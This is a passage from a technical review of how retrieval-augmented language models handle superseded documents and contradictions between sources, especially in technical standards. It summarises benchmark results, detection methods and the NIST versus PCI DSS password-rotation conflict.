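Yang and colleagues intend factual corruption to represent, among other things, an outdated value that nobody removed after a policy changed. The resemblance is fairly good, because a superseded standard, like the false articles, is fluent, relevant and confidently worded.

However, the old standard was once correct, so the model may have learned its limit in training. The retrieved passage then matches what the model learned, leaving no conflict to detect, even though the answer is wrong. The test may understate this danger because most of its models had already learned most of the right answers. It may also overstate the danger in another respect, because its false articles lacked the edition number and date that usually help identify an old standard.

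The test also puts both contradictory answers inside one article, whereas the old and new editions of a standard are separate documents with different dates.

The good scores for numeric typos are weak evidence that models can handle wrong numbers in standards. The article still marked the correct option, so a model could copy the letter and ignore the damaged number. In a standard, the number is often the answer, so a wrong limit is closer to factual corruption, which lowered the models' scores by 25 to 71 points compared with clean articles.

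Yang and colleagues present their benchmark as a way to compare models and kinds of error, and warn against using it to forecast failure rates in a particular knowledge base. The large difference between Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B is useful to anyone choosing a model, but an operator can learn little from the 30% figure about how often an assistant would quote an old edition.

### Tests with real changes

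In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used facts that had really changed. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and kept the old and new versions of each changed fact, such as which team a basketball player belongs to. This produced 96,124 questions, and they tested three models from 2024 on 10,000 of them. Every passage showed when it was last modified. In the prompt, they gave the current date and told the model to prefer the most recent information.

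An answer counted as perfect if it was right, missing if the model was unsure, and harmful if it was wrong. For every result in the table, the model received the current passage and one irrelevant passage. For the results in the "with" columns, it also received an outdated passage.

| Model | Perfect, without | Perfect, with | Harmful, without | Harmful, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 81.1% | 4.1% | 14.1% |
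| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 66.9% | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.8% | 54.5% | 3.5% | 19.9% |

Irrelevant passages did much less damage. Giving Llama 3.1 70B six of them instead of one lowered its share of perfect answers by less than a percentage point. The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search returned outdated passages without the current one, but they were more likely to say they didn't know when it returned nothing useful.

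A newer model, GPT-5.4 (2026), did better on a small set of questions. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses about 512,000 generated documents from an imaginary technology company. Twenty of its 500 questions concern a document that another one supersedes, as when a chat message updates a customer record. GPT-5.4 answered from documents found by three kinds of search.

| Search | Share of the needed documents found | Correct answers |
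|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 82.5% | 90% |
| AI agent searching the files | 72.5% | 80% |
| Embedding search | 55.0% | 60% |

The share of correct answers rose and fell with the share of documents found, so GPT-5.4 probably handled most conflicts well when it had both documents. The test had only twenty questions, so each one changes the score by 5 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 also graded the answers.

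The evidence on contradictory medical research is weaker. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, wrote six standard questions, on topics such as side effects, about each of 1,476 medicines regulated in Australia. Five models, the newest from 2025, answered each question from up to five research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. In one condition, the models received the most relevant abstracts. In the other two, they received the abstracts that a contradiction detector rated as conflicting most or least with the rest. The researchers compared the answers with official patient information.

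The score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words an answer shares with the official text. Averaged over the models, it was 0.131 with the most relevant abstracts and 0.114 with the most contradictory ones. The paper reports a fall of 18.2%, but its table gives about 12.5%. About three quarters of the fall occurred even with the least contradictory abstracts, where the score was 0.118, so most of it seems to come from using less relevant abstracts.

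The relevance ranking also favoured newer abstracts, so the effect of age can't be separated from that of relevance. A measure of shared words can give a high score to an answer with the wrong dose. The study is a reason to test for contradictions, but it doesn't show how many factual errors they cause.

### When one old document overturns a right answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* isolates the harm of an outdated document. Its 317 questions concern recommendations or rules that changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each model first answered without retrieval. For each question it answered correctly, the researchers asked again with one outdated document and counted how often the new answer was no longer correct.

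In the main test, the prompt instructed the model to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model had learned in training. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong when the model was given the old document.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5% | 61.8% | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.5% | 61.1% | 25.0% | 41.0% |
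| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 20.0% | 28.9% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6% | 34.7% | 16.7% | 41.2% |

The larger models were not consistently safer. In medicine they did worse, although they had known more of the answers beforehand.

The instruction causes many of the errors. On about 50 medical questions per model, the old document overturned 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's under a neutral prompt. Adding the instruction raised these figures to 75% and 66%. Developers of RAG assistants have good reason to include such an instruction, because it discourages the model from making things up, but it also tells the model to ignore what it knows about newer rules.

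These four models date from 2024, but GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had the same problem. On its own, it answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the subject. When given one outdated document, it changed 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, but only 12 of 46 in law. The samples for software and platform policy were too small to conclude much from.

Six Qwen and Llama models answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly when given the current medical document instead of the old one. They could use a document, but they were bad at recognising when one no longer applied.

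Prior and colleagues tested how language models answer legal questions when the law has changed since their training. In one of their German questions, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. An email has been enough since 1 January 2025, but the old law required a signed letter. The table shows how often two models reached the right outcome on 115 questions about recent changes like this one.

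| Information available | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 40% | 24% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% |
| Provisions in force on the date in the question, found by embedding search | 83% | 87% |
| The same provisions, chosen from a table of contents | 83% | 83% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can be right by luck. Neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any question when relying on training alone, but they did so about half the time when given the provisions in force. An engineer who checks only the final answer could therefore miss that an assistant relied on the wrong version.

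GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 3.7 rarely declined to answer when they should have. The prompt told both to decline if they lacked information, but GPT-5.1 never did when working from training alone, and Sonnet 3.7 declined only 22 of the 115 questions. GPT-5.2, by contrast, declined too often on 84 harder questions that combine several provisions. It declined 20 of them even with embedding search limited to the right date, while Claude Opus 4.5 declined none. Each model chose which statute to search, so differences in the retrieved text may explain part of this gap.

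The date filter removed the conflict before the model saw any text, so the model didn't have to resolve it. When Prior and colleagues switched the filter off for some of the questions, accuracy fell substantially.

The newest model these studies cover is GPT-5.5, and they include no models released in the second half of 2026. All of them are controlled experiments, and none documents a deployed assistant quoting a superseded standard to a user. They show that models can easily make this mistake, but not how often assistants make it in everyday use.

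### Telling the model when a document stopped applying

If an old document gets past the filter, the program can still mark it for the model, most simply by putting a date beside each passage. This worked well in Murshed's test, where the model usually had the current statement to compare with the old one. Ouyang and colleagues also showed their models the dates, but the models still made many errors with longer passages.

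Dates help much less when the old document is the only one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* tested this with 50 changes whose exact dates were known. Each model saw the same old document and the same question twice, and chose between the old answer and the new one. The only difference was the date on which the question was supposedly asked, which was before the change in one case and after it in the other. The result is a gap:

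$$G=R_{\text{valid}}-R_{\text{expired}}$$

R is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer. It is measured while the document is valid and again after it has expired, and the gap is the first value minus the second. A model that always switches at the right time has a gap of 1, and one that ignores the date has a gap of 0. In two further versions of the test, the prompt also included when the old document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

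| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly on 6 of the 50 questions when given only publication dates, and on all 50 when one added line of text gave an explicit end date. This makes sense, because a publication date can't show whether anything has replaced the document.

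The researchers also looked at how the two large models use the end date. They copied the model's internal activity at the question's date from the "still valid" prompt into the "expired" prompt, which moved the model's preference almost entirely back to the old answer. Doing the same at the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the network components involved also help the models compare ordinary dates and numbers, so the models seem to use a general ability to compare values.

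For standards, the program can write the line from the amendment record. A chunk from the heater standard might begin "H:2018, in force from 1 January 2019 to 30 June 2026, replaced by H:2025". The prompt should also give the date the question concerns, which may not be today's. An operator with a small model shouldn't rely on this method alone, since the best gap for a small model was 0.42. The test was also simpler than real use because the model had only two possible answers.

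A wrong label can make models handle outdated documents worse. In the medical test with a neutral prompt, describing the outdated document as "most current" raised the share of overturned answers from 37% to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the increase from 30% to 34% could be due to chance.

Asking the model whether a document is current is a poor substitute for an amendment record. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Labelling an outdated document as superseded also didn't stop the model from following it. On 53 questions that Llama could answer unaided, it labelled the outdated document as superseded every time it was asked about the document's status. When given the same document in a separate prompt with the instruction to follow it, the model got 35 of those questions wrong.

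Ouyang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. When the model correctly classified one passage as current and the other as outdated, 93% of its answers were perfect, compared with 25% when it misclassified both. When it correctly classified only the outdated passage, 36% of its answers were still harmful.

### The order of passages and the wording of the prompt

Changing the order of the passages is easy, but it can make answers worse. Ouyang and colleagues gave each model one current and one outdated passage and changed only which came first.

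| Model | Perfect answers, newest first | Perfect answers, oldest first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.1% | 70.0% |

Putting the newest passage first helped both Llama models but badly hurt Qwen. Operators therefore have to test passage order on the model they use and retest it after changing models.

Softer instructions make models somewhat less likely to abandon right answers. In the medical test from *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 45% of its right answers when the prompt asked it only to "consider" the documentation, and 66% when the prompt told it to follow the document. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 68% and 76%. A better instruction for standards might tell the model to follow a passage only if its stated period covers the date in question, though none of these studies tested that wording.

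### Training a model to weigh conflicting evidence

Other researchers change the model or add components to it. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, built an add-on called TCR that gives the language model three extra signals before it answers:

1. One encoder (another name for an embedding model) measures whether the passage is about the same subject as the question.
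2. A second encoder measures whether the passage is factually consistent with it.
3. A third signal estimates whether the model could answer the question from memory.

Ordinary embeddings mix subject and truth, whereas the two encoders are trained to separate them. Each training group contains four sentences: an original, a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence. The first encoder learns to place the original close to both the paraphrase and the contradiction, since all three share a subject, while the second learns to keep the contradiction apart. "The limit is 0.9 mA" and "the limit is 0.6 mA" should therefore be close together for the first encoder and far apart for the second.

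A small network converts the three signals into extra input for the language model, whose weights stay the same. TCR increases the parameter count by 0.3% and runs at about 94% of the original speed.

TCR brought useful but modest gains. On a test of conflict detection, it scored 84.3 out of 100, compared with 79.1 for the best rival method and 71.2 for a plain prompt. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3-8B answered 54.8% correctly with TCR and 51.2% with the next best method. With Qwen3-8B, the scores were 53.7% and 50.3%.

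It's unclear whether TCR helps a model resist misleading passages. According to the paper's summary, such passages overrode correct knowledge 29.3 percentage points less often with TCR. But in the results table, which labels lower scores as better, Llama-3-8B scores 61.9 with TCR and 19.5 with a plain prompt on one of the two test sets. The label may be reversed, since the paper also marks the highest scores as the best. Even then, none of the differences in the table is 29.3 points.

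Editing a model's internal activity while it answers has been less successful. *Stale-Document Poisoning* tested edits meant to push Qwen2.5-7B back towards the current answer. At best, they corrected 2 of 14 medical answers and 1 of 14 legal ones, no better than random changes of the same size.

None of TCR's three signals measures whether a passage is still in force, which is a more basic problem for standards. Ye and colleagues found that models replaced their own answer with the retrieved one about 42% of the time when the third signal was low, but only 4% when it was high. They suggest trusting the model's memory when that signal is above 0.7. This could work for facts that don't change, but a model that had learned the 2018 heater limit thoroughly would also score high, and the rule would make it reject the 2025 edition. Ye and colleagues report no test with superseded documents, so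 TCR would need one before being used for standards.

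## Detecting contradictions between documents

When two retrieved passages contradict each other, language models often follow the wrong one or blend them. Some developers therefore add a program that checks for contradictions before the model writes its answer. Filtering by date removes most conflicts between editions. Contradictions between documents that are all in force are harder to handle, such as when two current standards set different limits for the same heater.

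### What counts as a contradiction

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) searches for conflicting rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. It defines two rules of equal authority as inconsistent if both apply in some concrete situation and no behaviour satisfies both, even after the reader has taken exceptions, examples and other context into account.

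This definition is too narrow for an assistant that answers questions about standards. Suppose two current standards limit the leakage current of a portable heater, one to 0.9 mA and the other to 0.6 mA. A heater that leaks 0.5 mA satisfies both, so the standards are consistent in the sense above. But they give different answers about the limit, and a heater that leaks 0.8 mA passes one and fails the other. A more useful definition for an assistant is that two clauses contradict each other if they give incompatible answers about a case that both cover.

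Many clauses only look contradictory because they cover different cases or express the same value differently. These pairs are invented:

| What differs | First clause | Second clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | In homes, leakage must not exceed 0.6 mA | In hospitals, leakage must not exceed 0.1 mA |
| Date | Until 30 June 2026, the limit is 0.9 mA | From 1 July 2026, the limit is 0.6 mA |
| Unit | The limit is 0.6 mA | The limit is 600 µA |
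| Product class | Portable heaters may leak 0.6 mA | Fixed heaters may leak 3.5 mA |
| Condition | In normal use, the casing must stay below 85 °C | During the fault test, the casing must stay below 150 °C |
| Nothing relevant | Measure a portable heater's leakage after 10 minutes | Measure a portable heater's leakage after 30 minutes |

Only the last pair is a contradiction, and only if both clauses are in force for the same heater. Units can also produce borderline cases. "At least 25 mm" and "at least 1 inch" are nearly the same requirement, but an inch is 25.4 mm, so a gap of 25.2 mm meets only the first.

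A standard can also leave a question open without contradicting anything. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines two such faults in 5G specifications: a "gap", where no rule covers a valid message that can arrive, and a "fork", where the text allows two or more incompatible ways to handle it. Such faults can do as much harm as a contradiction. When a command to release a data session contained one outdated session number, one 5G implementation released a single session and another dropped the device's entire connection.

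### Comparing two clauses

The most transparent method extracts a claim from each clause and compares the claims field by field. Suppose another current standard, K, covers the same heaters as the invented standard H:2025.

| Field | H:2025 | K |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Portable heater | Portable heater |
| Quantity | Leakage current | Leakage current |
| Value | At most 0.6 | At most 500 |
| Unit | mA | µA |
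| Condition | After 30 minutes | After 30 minutes |
| In force | From 1 July 2026 | From 1 March 2025 |

The comparison takes four steps:

1. The program checks that the subject and the quantity match.
2. It converts the values to the same unit, so 500 µA becomes 0.5 mA.
3. It checks that the conditions and the periods in force overlap.
4. It compares the values. Since 0.6 and 0.5 differ, it reports a contradiction.

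The program's arithmetic is exact, but it can make mistakes when extracting values and their conditions from the documents. H:2025 refers to another standard for the measuring time, so the program has to look there to fill in that condition. If it drops the word "fixed" from "fixed heaters", it will report a contradiction that doesn't exist. A blank field should therefore mean "unknown", not "applies to everything".

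Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. An NLI model compares two texts directly, without extracting fields from them, and estimates a probability for each of these three labels. Such models are usually small and fast, but developers often train them on everyday sentences. A widely used training set has 570,000 sentence pairs based on image captions, many of them about scenes such as people ice skating. An NLI model also receives only the two texts, so it can't account for a definition four pages earlier that restricts one of them to fixed heaters.

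A large language model can read more of the surrounding text, but the wording of the prompt matters a great deal. Xie and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, groups of related rules from the Model Spec. When they simply asked for inconsistencies, the model reported 221, of which two reviewers confirmed 3, or 1.4%. They then required three things with every report:

- a concrete situation in which the conflict arises
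- an explanation of why both rules apply and can't both be satisfied
- an explanation of why the context doesn't resolve the conflict

With this requirement, the model reported 13 inconsistencies and the reviewers confirmed 5, or 38.5%. Pasting the whole document into a single prompt produced 16 reports, none of them correct. The model often missed a nearby exception that resolved the conflict.

The methods can also work in sequence. Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *ContraGen*, first use embeddings to find up to five similar sentences for each sentence. An NLI model then labels the pairs. GPT-4o judges those that the NLI model labels as contradictions and those about which it is unsure. A combined score weights each verdict by its confidence:

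$$s=\frac{p_N\,\ell_N+p_L\,\ell_L}{p_N+p_L}$$

Here ℓ is 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise, p is the confidence, and N and L stand for the NLI model and the language model. The program reports a contradiction if s is above 0.5, so when the two models disagree, it uses the label from the more confident one.

To save work, the program discards bullet points and sentences of fewer than ten words. This would be harmful for standards because it would drop requirements such as "The leakage current shall not exceed 0.6 mA", which has eight words.

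### Fifty million pairs and their false alarms

A knowledge base with n chunks contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of chunks, so 10,000 chunks form 49,995,000 pairs. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $34 for checking 5,000 pairs with GPT-4o-mini. At that price, checking every pair would cost about $340,000.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the bill. Let b be the share of pairs that really conflict. The detector's sensitivity, s, is the share of real conflicts it reports, and its specificity, c, is the share of harmless pairs it correctly passes. The share of its alarms that are right, its precision, is then

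$$\text{precision}=\frac{b\,s}{b\,s+(1-b)(1-c)}$$

If 1% of 10,000 candidate pairs conflict, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity finds 90 of the 100 conflicts but also raises 495 false alarms among the other 9,900 pairs. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct.

Far fewer than 1% of unfiltered pairs conflict. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) checked 700 random facts from the English Wikipedia against the rest of it. Their program flagged 44 facts and people confirmed 23, so at least 3.3% of the sample contradicted something elsewhere in Wikipedia. If 3.3% of 10,000 chunks each conflicted with one other chunk, there would be 165 conflicting pairs among the 50 million possible pairs. The same detector would find about 149 of them and raise 2.5 million false alarms.

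Grouping chunks by subject helps with both problems. If the 10,000 chunks fall into 500 subjects of 20 chunks each, every subject has 190 pairs, for a total of 95,000. If the conflicts lie within subjects, the detector still finds about 149 of them, and the false alarms drop to about 4,700. Precision is still only 3%, so the program should also discard pairs with different quantities, places or periods in force before running the detector.

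Checking the alarms with a second detector also helps. If it had the same accuracy and made its errors independently of the first, it would reduce the 585 alarms in the first example to 81 real conflicts and about 25 false alarms. Precision would rise to 77%, but the two detectors together would miss 19 of the 100 conflicts. Two language models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

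The choice of groups affects which contradictions the search finds. Xie and colleagues extracted 405 rules, which make more than 80,000 pairs, and grouped them by topic and authority into 32 sets of 5 to 26 rules. A rule could belong to several topics. When they grouped the rules by document section instead, the search found only one valid inconsistency, because the other conflicting rules were in different sections. Grouping standards by document would be worse still, because it would separate the clauses that an operator wants to compare.

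### Checking at ingestion or when a question arrives

After the first full check, the program only has to compare new text with existing text. A new document of 100 chunks makes about a million pairs with 10,000 existing chunks, or about 2,000 if each new chunk is compared only with the twenty existing chunks on its subject. No user is waiting for an answer during ingestion, so a person can review the flagged pairs. The check may also flag a forged amendment.

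Checking for contradictions at query time requires few comparisons. Five retrieved chunks make 10 pairs, and twenty make 190. The program can also use the question to ignore conflicts that don't affect the answer. But it can compare only the chunks that the search returned. If the chunk containing K's limit ranks sixth and the program retrieves five, the assistant will report the limit in H:2025 without mentioning the conflict with K.

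Combining ingestion-time and question-time checks avoids this. During ingestion, the program stores each confirmed conflict as a link between two chunks. When it retrieves one of them for a question, it also fetches the other, whatever its rank. It then only has to check whether the conflict matters for the date, place and product in the question.

### Tests with planted contradictions

Researchers rarely have a collection in which somebody has marked every contradiction, so most tests plant their own. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, used Claude 3 Sonnet to add contradictions to sets of encyclopedic documents. The test has 1,867 sets, 700 of them without a contradiction. The rest contain one of three types:

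- **Self-contradiction:** one document contradicts itself.
- **Pair contradiction:** two documents contradict each other.
- **Conditional contradiction:** two documents are compatible until a third rules out the combination. For example, a family always spends winter holidays in the tropics and also goes skiing every winter, but a third document limits it to one holiday a year.

The third type of contradiction is relevant to standards. For example, one standard may require a metal casing and another a plastic one, but they conflict only if a third document applies both to the same product. Checking every set of three documents separately takes a lot of computation, since 20 documents make 1,140 sets. Gokul and colleagues therefore gave the model all the documents at once.

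The models had to detect whether there was any contradiction, name its type, and pick out the documents involved. The table shows results for the first task.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Plain | 53.9% | 90.1% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Step-by-step reasoning | 71.0% | 95.1% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain | 67.9% | 91.6% | 53.5% |
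| Llama 3.3 70B | Step-by-step reasoning | 49.7% | 98.7% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Plain | 39.5% | 91.3% | 3.6% |

A program that always answered "yes" would be 62.5% accurate, because that share of the sets contains a contradiction. Only two of the eight combinations of model and prompt were more accurate.

Gokul and colleagues' conclusion that the models are very reliable when they flag a contradiction holds only because contradictions are so common in the test. The best model's figures imply that it wrongly flags about 5% of the document sets that have no contradiction, so if 1% of the sets contained one, only about a tenth of the contradictions it flagged would be real.

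The other tasks were also hard. The best model named the correct type of contradiction 40.1% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always answered "self-contradiction". Models also had to pick out the contradictory documents, and were scored on the overlap between their choices and the correct documents, where 1 is a perfect match. The best score was 0.73 when the model was given the type of contradiction and 0.62 when it wasn't.

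These are old models, and the test has flaws. Human annotators recognised 84 of 100 self-contradictions and pair contradictions, but only 17 of 40 conditional ones. Gokul and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the subtlety of conditional contradictions, but some examples may not be contradictions at all. In one example printed in the paper, the first two documents are identical.

Mantravadi and colleagues' test is closer to company documents. Its 84 documents were generated for a fictional aerospace company and contain six types of contradiction.

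| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Temporal | A programme starts on 15 January, or at the end of the first quarter |
| Numerical | A surplus of $12 million, or a deficit of $5 million |
| Authority | The compliance office issued a policy, or the strategy unit did |
| Process | Staff submit requests through a portal, or through administrators |
| Policy reversal | Remote work is mandatory, or forbidden |
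| Specificity | A rule applies worldwide, or only in Asia and the Pacific |

A related project, LegalWiz, applies the approach to legal documents.

People reviewed every candidate pair. Two annotators agreed on 95.0% of the 141 single-document pairs and 96.7% of the 426 cross-document pairs. The table compares the methods on the cross-document pairs.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
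| NLI model | 29.3% | 12.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 72.1% | 34.1% | 89.2% |
| Both combined | 87.8% | 57.8% | 73.8% |

These percentages imply that 65 of the 426 pairs were contradictions. A program that never reported a contradiction would have an accuracy of 84.7%, almost as high as the combined method's. The combined method raised false alarms on about 10% of the other pairs, so if 1% of pairs were contradictions, about 7% of its alarms would be right. GPT-4o alone would find more of the contradictions, but only about 3% of its alarms would be right.

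Within single documents, the combined method reached 92.6% precision and 83.3% recall. Mantravadi and colleagues conclude that self-contradictions are easier to find, whereas Gokul and colleagues found them the hardest. The two groups tested different tasks. Mantravadi and colleagues gave their detector two sentences that a search had already matched, while Gokul and colleagues gave a model many documents in which it had to find the sentences itself. Contradictions also made up a larger share of the single-document pairs, which by itself raises precision.

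People who read the generated documents in full noticed only 54% of the planted contradictions. Judging pairs of sentences was easier, but some labels are still debatable. For example, the annotators labelled two sentences as contradictory because one requires a five-phase quality check for new aircraft models and the other describes four phases for prototyping certain electronics. The sentences appear to describe different processes, and GPT-4o labelled them as compatible.

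### From detection to an answer with ConflictRAG

Detecting a conflict is useful only if the assistant then does something sensible with it. Wang and colleagues' system runs at query time and has four stages:

1. **Detection.** The program forms ten pairs from the five retrieved chunks. A small neural network compares the embeddings in each pair and estimates whether they conflict. If its confidence is below 70%, GPT-4o-mini decides.
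2. **Classification.** The program labels each pair as a factual conflict, a temporal conflict, a conflict of opinion or no conflict.
3. **Resolution.** For a temporal conflict, the latest source has priority. For a conflict of opinion, the program keeps every view. For a factual conflict, a language model scores each source on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. Criteria on which the sources differ most have the most weight.
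4. **Generation.** GPT-4o-mini writes an answer that names its sources and mentions the conflict.

In the two-step detector, the small network handled 73% of the pairs without calling a language model. The detector classified 90.8% of pairs correctly at 2.6 cents per question, compared with 89.2% for the small network alone. GPT-4o-mini, when used for every pair, classified 95.1% correctly at 6.8 cents per question. For questions about safety limits, four cents more seems a fair price for nearly halving the detection errors, though the check then takes 2.3 seconds instead of 0.8.

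The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct on three sets of general questions. The best competing method was a single prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to find, classify and resolve conflicts.

| Test | Plain RAG | Single prompt | ConflictRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictQA | 49.2% | 63.1% | 68.9% |
| NQ-Conflict | 53.4% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| AmbigQA | 46.8% | 60.5% | 65.8% |

A better prompt was thus enough to get most of the improvement over plain RAG. Some of ConflictRAG's remaining lead came from the format of its answers. When Wang and colleagues removed the notes about conflicts and judged the answers again, the scores fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points.

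Better detection alone would remove few of the remaining errors. On AmbigQA, a perfect detector would have raised the share of correct answers by only 1.9 points. The program assigned the wrong type to about a quarter of the pairs in NQ-Conflict. Its answers were least accurate on conflicts of opinion, where 60.4% were correct, but even on questions without any conflict, only 76.6% were correct.

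Giving priority to the latest source on a standard would cause the same errors as any other preference for the newest document, especially if the program mistook a conflict between two valid standards for a difference between an old version and a new one. The program should use an amendment record to settle such cases before a model scores anything.

### Contradictions in real standards

*CellularLint* (Rahman, Karim and Bertino, 2024) is the closest test of this problem. It searched four real 3GPP documents on connections and security in 4G and 5G networks for contradictions. The program cut the text into segments that each describe one event. The two 5G documents produced 3,529 segments, or about 6.2 million pairs. (The paper gives 12.45 million, which counts each pair twice.) The program then kept only the 2,541 pairs with a word-based similarity between 0.70 and 0.99, on the assumption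 that contradictory clauses share most of their wording without being identical.

Three small language models classified these pairs by majority vote. Rahman and colleagues had trained them on 3GPP text, then on the image captions, and finally on 450 3GPP pairs whose labels experts had corrected. Across the 4G and 5G documents, the program flagged 186 pairs. The researchers spent six hours reading the text around them and kept 157. They rejected the other 29 because the wider context, sometimes three or four pages earlier, removed the conflict.

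This looks much better than 15% precision, but Rahman and colleagues define inconsistency broadly, also counting pairs in which one passage omits a detail that the other contains. For example, one clause requires a phone to encrypt all messages of a certain kind after some point, and another has the same requirement "except for the messages specified in clause 4.4.5". Many readers would treat the second as the complete rule. The difference still matters in practice, since 4 of 17 commercial phones accepted unencrypted messages that a strict reading of the first clause forbids.

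The program ignored tables, where many standards put their limits. Rahman and colleagues also searched only Release 17, so that differences between versions would not cause false alarms, and left conflicts between versions to future work.

Newer models still need a structured task. Dang and colleagues had language models look for gaps and forks in 36 procedures from six 5G protocols. When they gave current models whole specifications with no other guidance, fewer than half of the findings proved valid on inspection. When they guided the models through a list of ways a procedure can be incomplete, two experts accepted 185 of 197 findings. But their method examines one document at a time and can't yet represent a conflict between two.

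Detectors also differ widely on real documents from other fields. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, checked the privacy policies of ten popular apps. PolicyLint, which predates the era of large language models, reported five contradictions, all false positives. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found substantially more real contradictions.

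Planted contradictions only partly resemble those found in standards. Mantravadi and colleagues told the language model to make its contradictions "hard and direct" and to avoid words such as "however" and "may". In the 3GPP documents, the disagreement often lies in an exception that one clause mentions and another leaves out. Numerical conflicts make up about 7% of the labels in ContraGen's documents. Of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected from Wikipedia, 54.7% concerned numbers, and 23.0% were numbers that differed by only one unit. Wikipedia isn't a collection of standards, but a test with as few numerical conflicts as ContraGen's is a poor guide to how well a detector will notice that two documents give different limits.

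One advantage of planted contradictions is that researchers know how many there are. Rahman and colleagues could check the pairs their program flagged, but not count the conflicts it missed. Published corrections could also provide known contradictions to test against. When a 3GPP Change Request or an ISO corrigendum repairs a contradiction, researchers could run a detector on the earlier text to see whether it finds the same contradiction.

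## When standards bodies disagree about what applies

Standards bodies sometimes contradict each other on purpose in documents that are both current. Neither document replaces the other, so an assistant can't use an amendment record to decide which one to follow. It has to work out which document governs the user's case, and sometimes has to report that both do.

### Why current standards differ

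Many countries adopt international standards but change parts of them. China's GB 9706.1-2020, the basic safety standard for medical electrical equipment, is a modified version of an IEC text from 2012. The IEC amended its standard in 2020, but that amendment doesn't alter the Chinese text. An assistant that treated the Chinese and IEC standards as editions of one document would give a manufacturer in China the wrong requirements.

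Other differences come from the industry a body serves. The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) writes PCI DSS, the security standard for card payments. PCI SSC (2023) explains that its standards may differ from other bodies' recommendations partly because they cover different industries and protect different information.

A standards body can also change how it interprets a standard without revising the text. According to Reflectiz's *PCI Council Revises FAQ 1331*, a vendor's blog post, the council did this on 4 August 2026. Until then, a merchant and its assessor could agree between themselves to use a self-assessment questionnaire's entry criteria to mark some requirements as not applicable. Now the merchant must first consult the card brands and its acquirer, the bank that processes its card payments. A knowledge base that contains only the standard would not include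 this change.

Finally, two bodies can look at the same risk and reach opposite conclusions, as they have with passwords.

### Do staff have to change their passwords every 90 days?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) forbids scheduled password changes. In *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4), Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) write that organisations "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". Organisations must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. Until July 2025, they could require scheduled changes without breaking a NIST requirement, because the previous edition only advised against them.

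PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), version 4.0.1, sets a different rule in requirement 8.3.9. If a password is the only thing a user needs to log in, the organisation must either make users change it at least once every 90 days or continuously analyse the security of accounts and adjust access automatically. PCI SSC's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) still describes version 4.0.1 as the current standard in June 2026.

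The council reasons that a long-lived password gives an attacker more time to crack it and use it. The usual counterargument is that people who have to change passwords regularly choose predictable variations, such as adding a 1 to the old one.

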